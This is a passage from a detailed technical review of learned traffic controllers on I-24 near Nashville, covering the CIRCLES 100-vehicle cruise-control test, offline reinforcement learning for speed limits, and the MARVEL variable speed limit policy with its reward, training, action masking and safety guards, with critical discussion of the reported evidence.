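The lead vehicle repeats its recorded driving whatever happens behind it. This is a reasonable simplification in a single lane, because drivers respond mainly to the car in front and traffic waves travel upstream, away from the leader. But it leaves controllers unable to prevent a jam ahead of the leader. If the recorded car slowed down at a bottleneck, the leader does too, even if a better controller would have prevented the congestion there.

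A bigger omission is that the simulation does not model the neighbouring lanes. On a real freeway, other drivers move into a 100-metre gap. Lichtlé and colleagues trained the policy without lane changes and added them only for evaluation, using a model they had fitted to I-24 data. At each time step, the model gives the probability that the car ahead leaves the lane and the probability that another vehicle cuts in, which depends on the gap and the speed of the car ahead. Because the simulation adds these vehicles without modelling the lane they came from, it cannot show whether that lane became faster or slower. On recording 5, even this simple model of lane changes reduced the gain from 17.1% to 8.4%.

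Before the large test, the consortium drove four cars with learned controllers on I-24 and replayed their trips in the simulator. Jang and colleagues report that the gap between simulation and reality was small. This comparison tests how well the simulator reproduces the controlled cars, but it is much weaker evidence about the human drivers behind them, whose cars use most of the fuel in the calculation.

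### The ring road

The idea of smoothing traffic with a few cars had already worked on a test track, without any learning. Stern, Cui and colleagues (2017), in *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*, put 21 or 22 cars on a single-lane circle 260 m around. They told the drivers to follow the car ahead and close any gap that opened. Waves formed within three minutes in all three experiments, although nothing on the track obstructed the cars. One car then began to drive differently:

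- In experiment A, a hand-written rule called FollowerStopper drove at a speed chosen by an observer, and slowed down only when the gap became too short.
- In experiment B, a trained human driver tried to do the same.
- In experiment C, another hand-written rule estimated the right speed from the car's own average over the last 38 seconds, about one lap.

| Experiment | Fuel with waves (l/100 km) | Fuel with control | Change in fuel | Change in throughput |
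|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: FollowerStopper | 24.6 | 14.1 | −42.5% | +14.1% |
| B: trained driver | 21.8 | 17.0 | −22.1% | +9.8% |
| C: own average speed | 29.0 | 20.9 | −28.1% | −2.5% |

In experiment A, hard braking fell from 8.6 events per vehicle per kilometre to 0.1. The wave disappeared when the controlled car drove at 7.5 m/s. At 8.0 m/s, the car was faster than the average traffic, so it had to brake again and brought the wave back.

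These experiments are good evidence of cause and effect. The same drivers were on the same track, the wave faded within minutes after one car changed how it drove, and in experiment A it returned after the researchers switched the controller off. The percentages are less reliable because they compare the first period with a wave to the best period under control, and fuel use varied a lot within an experiment. In the last 104 seconds of experiment A, with the controller off, fuel use averaged 17.4 litres, far below the 24.6 litres during the earlier wave.

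A ring is also an easy place to smooth traffic, because nobody can overtake, merge or cut in, and the smoothed traffic comes back to the controlled car on every lap. On a freeway, a car encounters each stretch of traffic only once.

### The policy that ran on I-24

The 100-vehicle test used a different policy from the one Lichtlé and colleagues evaluated. Most of the available cars were Nissan Rogues, in which the consortium could change only the settings of the factory-fitted adaptive cruise control. This system holds a set speed and slows down to keep a set gap to the car ahead. The deployed policy therefore outputs a set speed and one of three gap settings (roughly 1.2, 1.5 and 2.0 seconds). This gave the researchers less control than direct acceleration commands would have, but it let them use nearly 100 cars instead of a few and kept the manufacturer's safety functions active.

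To support as many kinds of car as possible, the researchers also removed the distance to the car ahead from the policy's inputs. The remaining inputs were a signal for whether there was a vehicle within about 80 m, the car's speed and recent motion, the current cruise settings and the planner's advice. The policy consisted of two networks, one for speeds below 60 mph and one for speeds above. The low-speed network saved more fuel in congestion but slowed free-flowing traffic by about 30%. After complaints from test drivers, the researchers limited the set speed to between 15 mph below and 5 mph above the car's recent average speed, and always between 20 and 73 mph.

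The speed planner ran on a central server. According to *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles (CAVs)*, the consortium's overview of the control system, it combined live traffic data from outside companies with data from the test cars and sent each car a target speed over the mobile phone network. CIRCLES's *Hierarchical Speed Planner for Automated Vehicles* lists two aims for the planner, saving fuel by smoothing waves and raising the throughput of bottlenecks. The overview describes the planner as an optimal control algorithm and lists deep RL among the techniques for the in-car controllers. The outside companies' data were average speeds for road segments about half a mile long, and they arrived about three minutes late. A wave moving at 15 km/h travels 750 m in that time, almost the length of a segment, so a car that followed the target speed exactly could slow down in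 the wrong place. The learned policy had to combine the target speed with measurements from the car's own sensors.

Jang and colleagues tested the deployed policy in simulation on single recordings, with 4% of cars controlled. On a recording with a wave, it reduced fuel use per mile by 17.5% or 23.0%, depending on the version of the planner. It saved 2.9% at a bottleneck and nothing in free flow. One of the consortium's hand-written controllers did better at the bottleneck, saving 4.0 to 4.9%, but none saved more than 14.9% on the wave. The researchers used these tests to choose which controller to deploy, so the winner's scores are probably somewhat too high.

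### Five mornings in November 2022

The cars drove in the morning rush hour from 14 to 18 November. Paid or volunteer drivers steered, and the learned policy controlled only speed, in westbound traffic on I-24. Jang and colleagues give this schedule:

| Day | Main fleet | Smaller trial group | Problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 80+ Nissans on factory cruise control | 5 with the learned policy | Planner sent only default values; cars slow to respond |
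| Tuesday | None, because of bad weather | 8 with the learned policy | None listed |
| Wednesday | 80+ with the learned policy | 10 with the learned policy, in both directions | Planner offline for about 10 minutes; some eastbound cars classed as westbound |
| Thursday | 80+ with the learned policy | 10 with a corrected version | Planner slow or not responding |
| Friday | 100 with the learned policy | None | None listed |

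Learned policies therefore controlled a large fleet on three mornings, and only Friday's run had no listed fault. Even on Friday, the number of cars they controlled may have been slightly below 100. The same paper mentions a group of Toyotas with a different controller, and *Design, Preparation, and Execution of the 100-AV Field Test* describes a fleet of 100 that used "various control algorithms". Piccoli's *Control of multi-agent systems* (2023) names Nissan, General Motors and Toyota as participants.

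The test cars also made up a smaller share of traffic than in most of the simulations. UC Berkeley's *CIRCLES*, the project's final report, puts their local share at "upwards of 2%", about half the 4% in the simulated tests.

### Waves and fuel on the road

Cameras on poles along 4.2 miles of the freeway recorded the test cars and the traffic around them, producing about 600,000 vehicle tracks each morning. The researchers did not measure the surrounding cars' fuel use directly but estimated it from each vehicle's speed, acceleration and type, and from the slope of the road.

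They had no record of what the same mornings would have been like without the test cars, and they considered the days too different to compare. Instead, they sorted vehicles by distance from the nearest active test car ahead, in steps of 50 m. They used the two busiest hours of Wednesday, Thursday and Friday, with over 2.5 million data points for each step. Vehicles close behind a test car drove more slowly on average, their speeds varied less, and they burned less fuel at any given moment.

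This pattern is what one would expect if the test cars smoothed the traffic, but it could also arise if they had no effect. Suppose one vehicle in 50 is a test car. In slow traffic with 20 m of road per vehicle, the nearest test car ahead is about 1,000 m away on average. In fast traffic with 50 m per vehicle, it is about 2,500 m away. Vehicles close to a test car will then be in slow traffic more often than vehicles far from one, whatever the controllers do.

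The lower fuel use per second near the test cars also does not show that vehicles there needed less fuel to cover the same distance. Those vehicles were slower, and a car usually burns less fuel per second when it slows down but can still burn more per kilometre. For example, a car that burns 1.0 gram per second at 20 m/s uses 50 grams per kilometre, while one that burns 1.2 grams per second at 25 m/s uses 48.

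Jang and colleagues also analyzed slower traffic, below 23 m/s, between 7 and 8 a.m. on Friday. They measured the spread of speeds and accelerations by the determinant of the covariance matrix, which was 10.2 for vehicles up to 300 m behind a test car and 14.4 for those 300 to 600 m behind. The area the data cover is proportional to the square root of the determinant, so it was about 16% smaller close to the test cars. Limiting the comparison to slow traffic removes part of the density problem, but traffic below 23 m/s still ranges from a standstill to over 50 mph. The analysis covers only one hour, and Jang and colleagues report no margin of error.

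Despite warning about comparing days, the researchers also compared Friday with Tuesday, but this comparison adds little evidence of an effect. They describe Tuesday as a day without test cars, though their own schedule lists eight that morning, and the weather was bad. They write in the text that speeds varied less on Friday, but in the caption of the Friday chart that the standard deviation tended to be higher.

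Jang and colleagues call their findings preliminary and say that further analysis could change them. *CIRCLES*, the project's web page at Vanderbilt University, goes further and says the experiment demonstrated that automated vehicles making up about 5% of traffic can smooth waves and reduce fuel use for everyone. The ring-road experiments support the part about smoothing waves, but under much simpler conditions. The I-24 data are consistent with the claim but don't establish how much of the difference the test cars caused.

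### The 15–20% figure

Some accounts of the 100-vehicle test report an energy saving of 15 to 20%, but the origin of this figure is unclear. Jang and colleagues give no percentage for fuel saved on the road, and the only energy saving in their conclusion is 9%, in simulation. Other simulated results fall in the 15–20% range, including 15.4% and 20.0% on recording 6 and 17.5% for the deployed policy on a wave, but this does not prove that the road figure came from a simulation.

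The figure should not count as a measured causal effect, because the published road analysis has no comparison that could isolate one. If it refers to fuel use near the test cars, it is an association that differences in traffic density and speed could partly or fully explain. If it comes from replayed drives, it depends on simulated drivers that the researchers selected because they amplify waves. Neither reading supports a claim that all traffic on I-24 used 15 to 20% less fuel that week.

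### Learning speed limits from logged traffic

Replaying recorded driving works for a cruise controller because the controlled car hardly affects the car ahead. It doesn't work for a controller that sets speed limits, because the recorded speeds reflect the limits that drivers saw at the time. If a new policy chose different limits during a replay, the recorded traffic would still slow down as it had under the old ones.

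Agencies with electronic signs do have logs of sensor readings and posted limits. Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy on such records without new experiments. Each record contains a traffic state $s$, the limit $a$ that the old controller posted, the reward $r$ and the next state $s'$. A standard method, Q-learning, uses them to estimate the long-term value $Q$ of each limit in each state. For every record, it moves the estimate $Q(s,a)$ toward

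$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a').$$

The trouble comes from the maximum, which is taken over all limits, including those the old controller never posted in that state. Suppose its rule was to post 50 mph whenever traffic averaged 45 to 55 mph. Ten thousand records of such traffic would all come from a limit of 50, and none from 30, 40, 60 or 70. A neural network still estimates a value for each of those four limits by extrapolating from other situations. If none of them is really better than 50, but the estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 10 vehicle-hours, the highest of the four estimates will be too high by about 10 vehicle-hours on average. A program that could try that limit on the road would soon correct the error. A program learning from a fixed log can't, and the formula passes the inflated value on to earlier states.

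Comparing different traffic states does not fill the gap. Low limits appear mostly when traffic is already slow, so a naive analysis would conclude that they cause congestion. The usual remedy is to compare different limits in the same state, but a fixed rule posts only one limit in each. The same difficulty appears when researchers try to evaluate a new policy by reweighting the old records. If $\mu(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the old controller posts limit $a$ in state $s$, and $\pi(a \mid s)$ the probability under the new policy, each decision needs the weight

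$$w = \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\mu(a \mid s)}.$$

If the new policy would choose a limit half the time and the old controller chose it 5% of the time, each record with that limit gets a weight of 10, so a few records dominate the result. If the old controller never chose that limit, there are no records to reweight.

Logs are more useful where the old system set different speed limits in nearly identical conditions. Operators sometimes override the automatic limit, and a rule that switches at 45 mph treats traffic at 44.9 and 45.1 mph differently. Such cases allow a fair comparison between two neighbouring limits, but they are little help in evaluating a very different strategy, such as slowing traffic a mile earlier. A cautious offline method can keep the new policy close to the logged decisions, which makes large errors less likely but also rules out large improvements.

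Researchers can also collect the missing data on the road in small amounts. In 2022, Han, Hegyi and colleagues, at Southeast University in Nanjing and Delft University of Technology, published an iterative scheme for doing this with speed limits that counter jam waves. Each round tries new limits both in a traffic model and on the road, then updates the policy with the results from real traffic, so that road data gradually replace what the policy learned from the model. Most of the trial and error happens offline, which should spare drivers much of the delay that random exploration would cause.

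For example, suppose the model predicts that a limit of 50 mph saves 20 vehicle-hours per wave and a limit of 60 saves 12. The signs post 50, and the actual saving is only 5. After the update, 60 looks better, so the signs post it in the next round. The scheme can correct overestimates of a limit's savings this way, but it is less likely to correct underestimates. If the model wrongly predicts that 40 mph would cause delays, the program may never post 40 and so never collect the data needed to correct the prediction.

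The evidence for the scheme also comes from a simulator. A macroscopic traffic model stood in for the real freeway, and the scheme handled an inaccurate training model better than earlier methods did. On an actual road, demand and weather would differ from one round to the next, so the program would need data from many waves to tell whether a better limit or easier conditions had improved traffic. The agency would also have to post limits whose effects it did not yet know.

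## The variable speed limit deployment on I-24 in Nashville

Researchers at Vanderbilt University trained the policy that began setting speed limits on I-24 in March 2024. They did all the training in a simulator, then ran the policy on live traffic data for two months, without connecting it to the signs, before the state allowed it to change any limits.

### The road and its signs

The signs cover 17 miles of I-24 between Nashville and Murfreesboro, where the road has eight to ten lanes and carries more than 160,000 vehicles a day. They hang on gantries (frames above the road) about half a mile apart, with 34 for westbound drivers heading into Nashville and 33 for eastbound drivers. Sixty radar units, roughly 0.3 miles apart, measure the traffic in every lane. The limits are legally binding, according to slides by the Tennessee Department of Transportation (2023), and the control room has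 to post the same limit over all lanes.

The Tennessee Department of Transportation's *ATCMTD Final Report for the TDOT Artificial Intelligence-Based Decision Support System (DSS)* (2025) calls I-24 the most congested highway in the state, with one of the highest crash rates. Adding lanes would cost billions of dollars, so the state invested in signs, sensors and software instead. The variable speed limits are part of the I-24 SMART Corridor project, which also includes signals that close individual lanes after a crash, emergency pull-offs and connected traffic lights on a parallel road.

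The signs went live on 20 June 2023 under a hand-written rule. When speed, volume or occupancy stayed past a threshold for long enough, the rule posted the slowest speed measured nearby, rounded to the nearest 10 mph. Each sign farther upstream then showed 10 mph more than the next sign downstream. *MARVEL*, by Zhang and colleagues, lists ten variable speed limit systems, from the New Jersey Turnpike in the 1960s to I-24 in 2023, all of them rule-based. On 17 September 2023, a rule-based version of new software called the Artificial Intelligence Decision Support System (AI-DSS) went live, and on 8 March 2024 the learned policy replaced the rule.

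These dates affect which improvements can be credited to the learned policy. One control-room operator told the state's evaluators that the signs responded much better once the activation threshold fell from three minutes to 30 seconds. The operator was answering questions about the months before the learned policy took over, so the faster response may have come from the new software instead.

The state had planned to develop the AI with data from the new roadside equipment. Supply and construction problems delayed the equipment until June 2023, so the team turned to simulation. The state now recommends waiting until devices and data are complete before building a model, and the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Validate Field Devices and Data Streams Before Initiating Artificial Intelligence-Based Decision Support* (2026) repeats this advice. Earlier sensor data would have helped make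 the simulated traffic more realistic, but it could not have shown how drivers respond to the limits, because the signs were not yet working.

### The reward, term by term

All 67 signs share one neural network, which sets each sign's limit between 30 and 70 mph based on five inputs (speed and occupancy from two sensors, plus the downstream sign's limit). A previous version also used traffic volume, but the researchers found that volume added little useful information and might lead the policy to choose the wrong limits.

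*MARVEL* gives the reward in full. Let $v_i$ be the speed measured at sign $i$ in mph, $a_i$ the limit it chooses, and $a_{i-1}$ the limit at the next sign downstream. The adaptability term is a penalty for missing congestion:

$$r^a_i = \begin{cases}-10 & \text{if } v_i \le 35 \text{ and } a_i \ne 30\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The safety term rewards limits that step down gradually toward a queue. With $c$ for a fixed positive reward, it is

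$$r^s_i = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } a_{i-1}=30 \text{ and } a_i \in \{30, 40\}\\ c & \text{if } (a_{i-1}, a_i) \text{ is } (40,50),\ (50,60),\ (60,70) \text{ or } (70,70)\\ -2\,\dfrac{a_i-a_{i-1}}{10} & \text{if } a_i > a_{i-1}+10. \end{cases}$$

The sign farthest downstream always gets 0, because it has no neighbour to match. The mobility term rises from 0 in standing traffic to 1 at 70 mph or more:

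$$r^m_i = \frac{e^{\min(v_i,\,70)/70}-1}{e-1}.$$

The total is $0.2\,r^a + 0.3\,r^s + 0.5\,r^m$. The researchers chose these weights by trying different values and comparing the results.

Suppose traffic is moving at 20 mph and the next sign downstream shows 30 mph. Posting 30 mph gives a reward of about 0.10, all from the mobility term. Posting 40 mph incurs a 2-point penalty for not responding to the congestion, for a total of −1.90. Posting 70 mph also breaks the step-down rule, which brings the total to −4.30.

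The mobility term has the largest weight but the least influence in this example. Speeding up traffic from 20 to 70 mph would add only 0.4 to the reward for that step, a fifth of the penalty for failing to post 30 mph. The term depends on measured speed rather than the posted limit, so the policy can raise it only by changing how people drive, which is difficult in a simulation where few drivers obey the limit.

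The reward therefore nearly specifies a rule that an engineer could write by hand: post 30 mph in congestion, add 10 mph at each sign upstream, and otherwise post 70 mph. Zhang and colleagues compared the policy with the old I-24 rule, which resembles this one but follows measured speeds more closely. They did not test a hand-written version of the rule their reward implies, so it is unclear how much the neural network adds.

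The researchers examined which inputs drive the policy's decisions, using a method that attributes a change in output to changes in each input. When a sign switched between high and low limits, the traffic speed and occupancy at that sign mattered most. In the transition zone ahead of a queue, the limit selected for the downstream sign mattered more. These results agree with the intended design, but they are based on only five examples of each of six kinds of change.

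### Training on one merge

The researchers trained the policy in TransModeler, a commercial traffic simulator. They modeled seven miles of westbound I-24 with four lanes, a sign every half mile, and 5% of drivers obeying the signs. The policy learned to control the eight signs upstream of a busy on-ramp, while the other seven always showed 70 mph. About 1,000 vehicles per hour entered from each of the ramp's two lanes. Each run covered one complete jam, always at the same merge, with the queue building in the first hour and clearing in the second.

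The training algorithm was MAPPO, short for multi-agent proximal policy optimization. It repeats these steps:

1. The current network sets the limits for all eight signs during a simulated two-hour run, and the program records every input, choice and reward.
2. A second network, called the critic, estimates the return to expect from each situation. The amount by which a choice turned out better or worse than expected is its advantage, $A$.
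3. The program adjusts the policy to make choices with a positive advantage more likely, and those with a negative advantage less likely.
4. After 15 passes over the data, it discards them and starts a new run with the updated policy.

To keep one lucky run from changing the policy too much, the third step limits the useful size of each change. If $\rho$ is the new probability of a choice divided by the old one, the algorithm maximises the average of

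$$\min\big(\rho A,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,A\big),$$

where "clip" keeps $\rho$ between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$. With the common setting $\epsilon = 0.2$, raising the probability of a good choice from 10% to 12% improves the score, but raising it further brings no extra gain in that round.

The critic receives traffic data from all the signs, while the policy receives only its five inputs. This helps because the reward at one sign depends on what its neighbours do. The researchers trained another version whose critic had only local information. In one simulated test, that version failed to post 30 mph in congested traffic 55 times per run, compared with 19 for MAPPO. The critic isn't needed after training, so the policy can run on a real freeway without data from the whole road.

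Training took about 12.5 hours on a desktop computer. Rewards rose quickly over the first 10,000 time steps (about 83 two-hour runs), then fluctuated. Zhang and colleagues attribute the fluctuation to the difficulty of coordinating the signs and to the conflict between safety and mobility.

### The test on 34 signs, and the 63.4% and 58.6% figures

The researchers next tested the policy, without further training, on a simulated 17-mile stretch with 34 westbound signs. They ran three scenarios ten times each. *MARVEL* reports that the policy improved safety by 63.4% and mobility by 58.6%, though neither figure measures crashes or travel time.

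The safety measure compares the speed at a sign with the speed at the next sign upstream. If the speed at the sign is lower, drivers are heading into slower traffic, and the measure is the standard deviation of the two speeds divided by their mean. Otherwise it is zero. For speeds of 30 mph at the sign and 60 mph upstream, the standard deviation is 15 mph, the mean is 45 mph and the measure is 0.33. The researchers averaged all the values above 0.1.

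Because the average ignores small values, it can fall when a controller adds mild slowdowns. Suppose ten places have severe slowdowns with a value of 0.43, and a controller adds ten mild ones of 0.13. The average falls to 0.28, although every severe slowdown is still there. The improvement in the simulations may well be real, but this average alone can't show whether severe slowdowns became rarer.

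The mobility measure, presumably in miles, is the greatest total length of road on which traffic averages less than 35 mph. The table gives the results for the version of the policy that later ran on I-24. That version cannot choose speed limits that break the step-down rule.

| Simulated test | Measure | No control | Old I-24 rule | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two bottlenecks, 5% compliance | Speed variation | 0.43 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
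| | Longest queue | 4.8 | 7.2 | 6.2 |
| One bottleneck, 50% compliance | Speed variation | 0.41 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| | Longest queue | 1.5 | 8.7 | 3.6 |
| One bottleneck, 100% compliance | Speed variation | 0.41 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| | Longest queue | 1.6 | 11.9 | 6.5 |

Both headline figures match the test with 50% compliance, but they use different baselines. Speed variation fell 63.4% relative to no control, from 0.41 to 0.15. The longest queue fell 58.6% relative to the old rule, from 8.7 to 3.6. In the same test, the learned policy was no safer than the old rule, and its longest queue was 2.4 times as long as with no control.

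The 5% test is probably the better guide to I-24, because the researchers expected few drivers to obey. In that test, the longest queue under the learned policy was 14% shorter than under the old rule but 29% longer than with no control. The simulator has no capacity drop, which biases the comparison with no control against both controllers. On balance, the learned policy gave about as much warning as the old rule and slowed traffic less.

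### Choices that made the transfer easier

The policy needs only speeds and occupancies, which ordinary roadside sensors can supply. Some other multi-agent designs assume that signs can send limits directly to connected vehicles, which then obey, so those designs could not be deployed until such vehicles are available.

Local inputs allowed the researchers to train the controller on eight signs and deploy it on 67. A controller that used data from the whole road would need a new neural network for every road length. The drawback is that information about a distant queue reaches a sign only through its neighbour's limit. If one sign shows 30 mph, the next three upstream can show 40, 50 and 60, and the fourth shows 70. Drivers then see the first reduced limit about 1.5 miles before the sign showing 30. The program starts at the downstream end, so all the reduced limits appear in a single update.

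A shared network also does not account for local differences. For example, it has no input for a sign's maximum limit, so a fixed rule has to correct its output wherever the maximum is below 70 mph.

The modest objective probably helped the deployment most, because a policy that mainly warns drivers of slow traffic can work despite errors in the simulated capacity. However, such a policy gives up most of the reduction in delay that, in control theory, comes from holding traffic back before a bottleneck.

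The researchers also avoided training the network on the road. They trained it in a simulator and then added fixed rules around it, so that engineers could test the same network before each release. In its final report, the state says that the AI-DSS is "now learning from real-world scenarios and data inputs", but the technical papers do not describe any such training. Zhang and colleagues list retraining on recorded road data only as a possible future step. The state may be referring to software updates or to the live data that the network uses.

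### From the radar to the sign

The AI-DSS connects the policy to SmartWay CS, the software that operators use in the traffic management center (TMC). Its design dates from before the signs. According to *System architecture for AI-enabled corridor management* (2022), a thesis from Vanderbilt, the software had already passed an acceptance test with the state. It works as follows:

1. SmartWay CS sends the latest traffic data to the AI-DSS.
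2. The AI-DSS fills in missing readings and selects one sensor for each sign.
3. It runs the network for each sign, starting at the downstream end, and applies the state's rules for posted limits.
4. SmartWay CS checks the limits again and sends them to the signs.

For each sign, the software selects one sensor from those between that sign and the next one downstream. If their occupancies are all high or all low, it uses the sensor with the lowest speed. Otherwise, it uses the one with the highest occupancy. The policy therefore tends to receive data from the worst traffic ahead of the sign, so one slow spot is enough to lower the limit.

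The system sets speed limits without operators approving each one. It makes a decision for each of the 67 signs every 30 seconds, or about 193,000 decisions a day. The operators watch the road, record incidents and can set lower maximum limits, for instance during roadworks. Other suggestions from the AI-DSS get more human attention. When it proposes new traffic-light timings on the parallel roads, it emails the cities concerned for confirmation.

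Operators also get information about the road from the system. One operator set the display to show only signs with reduced limits, which made it easy to spot crashes and debris. She described this in 2023, when the old rule still set the limits, so it is a benefit of automatic speed limits in general.

### Two months without control

From 1 January to 8 March 2024, the policy ran in an open-loop test, in which it received live data from I-24 and chose limits that the signs did not show. Zhang and colleagues describe the morning of 8 January, when congestion began around 5:30 and several stop-and-go waves followed. A crash at about 9:10 caused another queue. The policy chose lower limits upstream of several early waves and of the crash, though its training had included neither crashes nor deliberately created waves.

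This is useful evidence for a warning system, because researchers can check whether there was slow traffic ahead without changing any signs. It is weaker evidence of the effect on traffic, because drivers that morning were responding to limits chosen by the old rule. The paper's judgement is also based on visual inspection of a map of speeds and limits for a single day.

The data had also changed since training, from one-minute averages to 30-second reports. In the simulator, the policy apparently made one decision per minute, because a two-hour run had 120 steps. The radar units on I-24 can measure single vehicles, but the state set them to report averages to match older sensors elsewhere in Tennessee. Zhang and colleagues write in *Real-World Deployment and Assessment...* that the system averages the readings over 90 seconds before the policy receives them.

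The policy's inputs are therefore smoother than the raw 30-second reports, but they react more slowly. Suppose traffic slows suddenly from 60 mph to 20 and the number of passing vehicles stays the same. The next three averages are about 47, 33 and 20 mph. The average takes a full minute to fall below 35 mph, the threshold used to define congestion in training, and in that time a queue growing at 15 km/h extends 250 metres upstream. One-minute averages would have a similar delay, so the mismatch with training is probably mild. But the policy now runs twice as often as in training, and each decision shares two-thirds of its data with the previous one.

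### Sixteen releases

New versions of the software pass through five separate installations. Three are at Vanderbilt, for development, for testing and for mirroring the live system. The state has the other two, one for demonstrations and one that controls the signs. Zhang and colleagues describe the path of a new version:

1. Developers write and debug it with real-time data.
2. They run it in the test installation for about a month and watch the limits it would post.
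3. The state connects it to SmartWay CS and works through a checklist of required responses, called user acceptance testing.
4. If it passes, it goes into live operation, and the mirror at Vanderbilt helps engineers find faults quickly.

When open-loop tests revealed unsuitable behaviour, the researchers revised the rules around the learned policy and tested again. The policy began controlling all 67 signs on 8 March 2024. By then drivers had seen changing limits for almost nine months and the AI-DSS had run a rule-based version for nearly six, so the policy was the main change. If the signs, software and policy had all gone live together, any fault would have been harder to trace.

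By December 2024, the team had taken 16 releases through this process, adding functions and data feeds and refining the speed-limit algorithm. Results from the road therefore come from a system that engineers kept improving rather than one fixed controller. Zhang and colleagues published the deployed algorithm with data from a typical morning peak, so other researchers can reproduce its outputs for that morning.

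### Is it still running?

In March 2025, Zhang and colleagues wrote that the system was still operating. CPS-VO's anniversary notice, *AI-Driven Speed Control System Marks One Year of Safer Roads on I-24*, reports 70 million decisions and 55 million trips in the first year. All 67 signs running nonstop for 365 days would produce 70.4 million decisions, so if the reported figure comes from the system's logs, the system must have run almost continuously. In July 2025, the state's final report still listed the AI-DSS as in full-time use at the control room.

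It is unclear from public documents whether the learned policy is still running in late 2026. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Deploying an Artificial Intelligence-based Decision Support System (AI-DSS) with Variable Speed Limits* (2026) was published in July 2026, but it summarises the state's report and its data end in December 2024. The Tennessee Department of Transportation's project page, *Interstate 24 SMART Corridor*, is undated and lists the traffic lights on the parallel roads as not yet launched. According to the final report, that work finished in November 2024, so the page probably predates that. None of these documents mentions a shutdown, so the policy is probably still running.

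The project has grown more slowly than planned. In 2023, the state intended to add ramp metering along I-24 in a third phase and expected plans for it by October 2024. The 2025 report says that design of the third phase had not started and gives no construction date.

Larger changes to the road may come first. The Duck's *TDOT and DriveTN Advance Concession Agreement for I-24 Southeast Choice Lanes* (2026) reports that the state and a private partner reached commercial close on 30 September for a $24.8 billion agreement for toll lanes on I-24 southeast of Nashville. If traffic in those lanes moves at a different speed, averaging across all lanes would hide a queue in some of them, and the requirement to post one limit for all lanes would be harder to justify.

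There is no sign of a second site. According to the 2025 report, the state was exploring expansion and looking for candidate roads in each major metropolitan area. All the state's regions use the same version of SmartWay CS, so installing the software elsewhere should be fairly easy. The equipment is a bigger obstacle, since the AI-DSS accounted for only about $5.8 million of the project's $74.5 million cost. The policy might also need more work than the software, because a road with signs two miles apart or a normal limit of 55 mph would differ from everything it trained on. The researchers would have to retrain it or let the fixed rules override it more often.

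## Operating rules for posted speeds and the code that enforces them

The fixed rules around the I-24 policy enforce four requirements for posted speed limits. Zhang and colleagues give a source for each:

| Requirement | Source | Limits that would break it |
|---|---|---|
| Limits step down by at most 10 mph from one sign to the next | The US manual on traffic signs | 70, 50, 30 |
| Limits stay close to the actual speed of traffic | The traffic management center (TMC) | 30 in traffic moving at 60 |
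| No limit exceeds the local maximum | The state, or TMC operators during roadworks and other special events | 70 where the maximum is 55 |
| No single sign shows a higher limit than both its neighbours | "Local design requirements" | 30, 60, 50 |

The examples list the limits in the order drivers see them. The 10 mph rule applies only when limits decrease, so a sign showing 70 may follow one showing 30. The rule against a single sign with a higher limit than the signs on either side probably exists because the signs are only half a mile apart. A driver who saw 30, 60 and 50 would speed up for about half a minute and then have to slow down again. Two signs in a row may show the same higher limit, as in 30, 60, 60, 50.

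None of the four rules limits how often a sign may change. This gap is fairly small, because each driver passes a sign only once and notices differences between signs, not changes over time.

### The 10 mph step in the US manual

Zhang and colleagues attribute the step limit to the Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices (MUTCD), the national rulebook for signs, signals and road markings. Their 2024 paper cites the 2009 edition. The current 11th edition took effect on 18 January 2024 (Federal Register, 2023), seven weeks before the learned policy began controlling the signs.

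FHWA's *MUTCD 11th Edition* (2023) separates standards, which agencies must follow, from guidance, which they should follow, and options, which they may use. Its section on speed limit signs makes variable limits an option. It requires limits in multiples of 5 mph but sets no maximum difference between neighbouring signs.

The 10 mph figure does appear in the guidance for temporary traffic control zones, which cover roadworks, incidents and planned events. FHWA recommends reducing the limit there by no more than 10 mph unless the zone's layout requires a larger reduction, in which case it recommends stepping the limit down in advance. The figure also appears in the manual's chapter on warning signs. In the version that Wisconsin DOT publishes, drivers should get an advance warning sign before the limit falls by more than 10 mph, which implies that larger reductions are expected sometimes.

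So these provisions don't impose a 10 mph cap on signs that warn of everyday congestion. Tennessee's rule looks like a stricter version of the guidance for temporary zones. The state has good grounds for it, because the research FHWA cites would also apply to a queue. Large reductions, such as 30 mph, increase speed differences between vehicles and the potential for crashes more than reductions of up to 10 mph do.

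Whether the steps between posted speeds are a national standard or a local choice would matter on a road with signs farther apart. On I-24, the signs showing 60, 50 and 40 before a 30 span 1.5 miles. With signs two miles apart, the same sequence would span six miles, and drivers would see the first reduced limit more than five minutes before they reached the sign showing 30. A state with such a road might prefer steps of 20 mph, and these sections would not forbid them.

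### Masking and the three guards

The code enforces the step limit by action masking, which removes forbidden speeds before the program chooses one. The network gives each of the five speeds a probability. If $a_{i-1}$ is the limit intended for the next sign downstream, the program removes every speed in the set

$$\{a \in \{30,40,50,60,70\} : a > a_{i-1}+10\}$$

and chooses among the rest. At least 30 and 40 always remain, because no sign intends less than 30.

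Masking can change which speed limit is most likely. Suppose the network gives a probability of 5% to 30 mph, 10% to 40, 15% to 50, 10% to 60 and 60% to 70. If the next sign downstream is due to show 40, the mask removes 60 and 70. The remaining probabilities, rescaled to add up to 100%, are 17% for 30 mph, 33% for 40 and 50% for 50. The most likely limit is now 50 mph instead of 70.

The other requirements have safety guards, which correct a limit after the policy has chosen it. The speed-matching guard uses the measured speed $v_i$ and the occupancy $o_i$. Let $f(v_i)$ be the measured speed rounded up to the next multiple of 10, and let "clip" keep a value between 30 and 70. The guard's output is

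$$V_i = \begin{cases} \mathrm{clip}\big(\min(a_{i-1}+10,\ f(v_i)),\,30,\,70\big) & \text{if } a_i = 30\\ \mathrm{clip}\big(f(v_i),\,30,\,70\big) & \text{if } a_i = 70 \text{ and } o_i \ge o_{\text{thr}}\\ a_i & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The guard changes only choices of 30 and 70, where Zhang and colleagues think the chosen limit is most likely to be far from the actual speed. It changes a 70 only if occupancy has reached a threshold $o_{\text{thr}}$. That condition probably keeps a few slow vehicles on a nearly empty road from lowering the limit.

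The program works upstream from the last sign, and each sign's corrected limit becomes an input for the next. Once it has been through all of them, it applies the local maximum:

$$V'_i = \min(V_i,\ V_{\max}).$$

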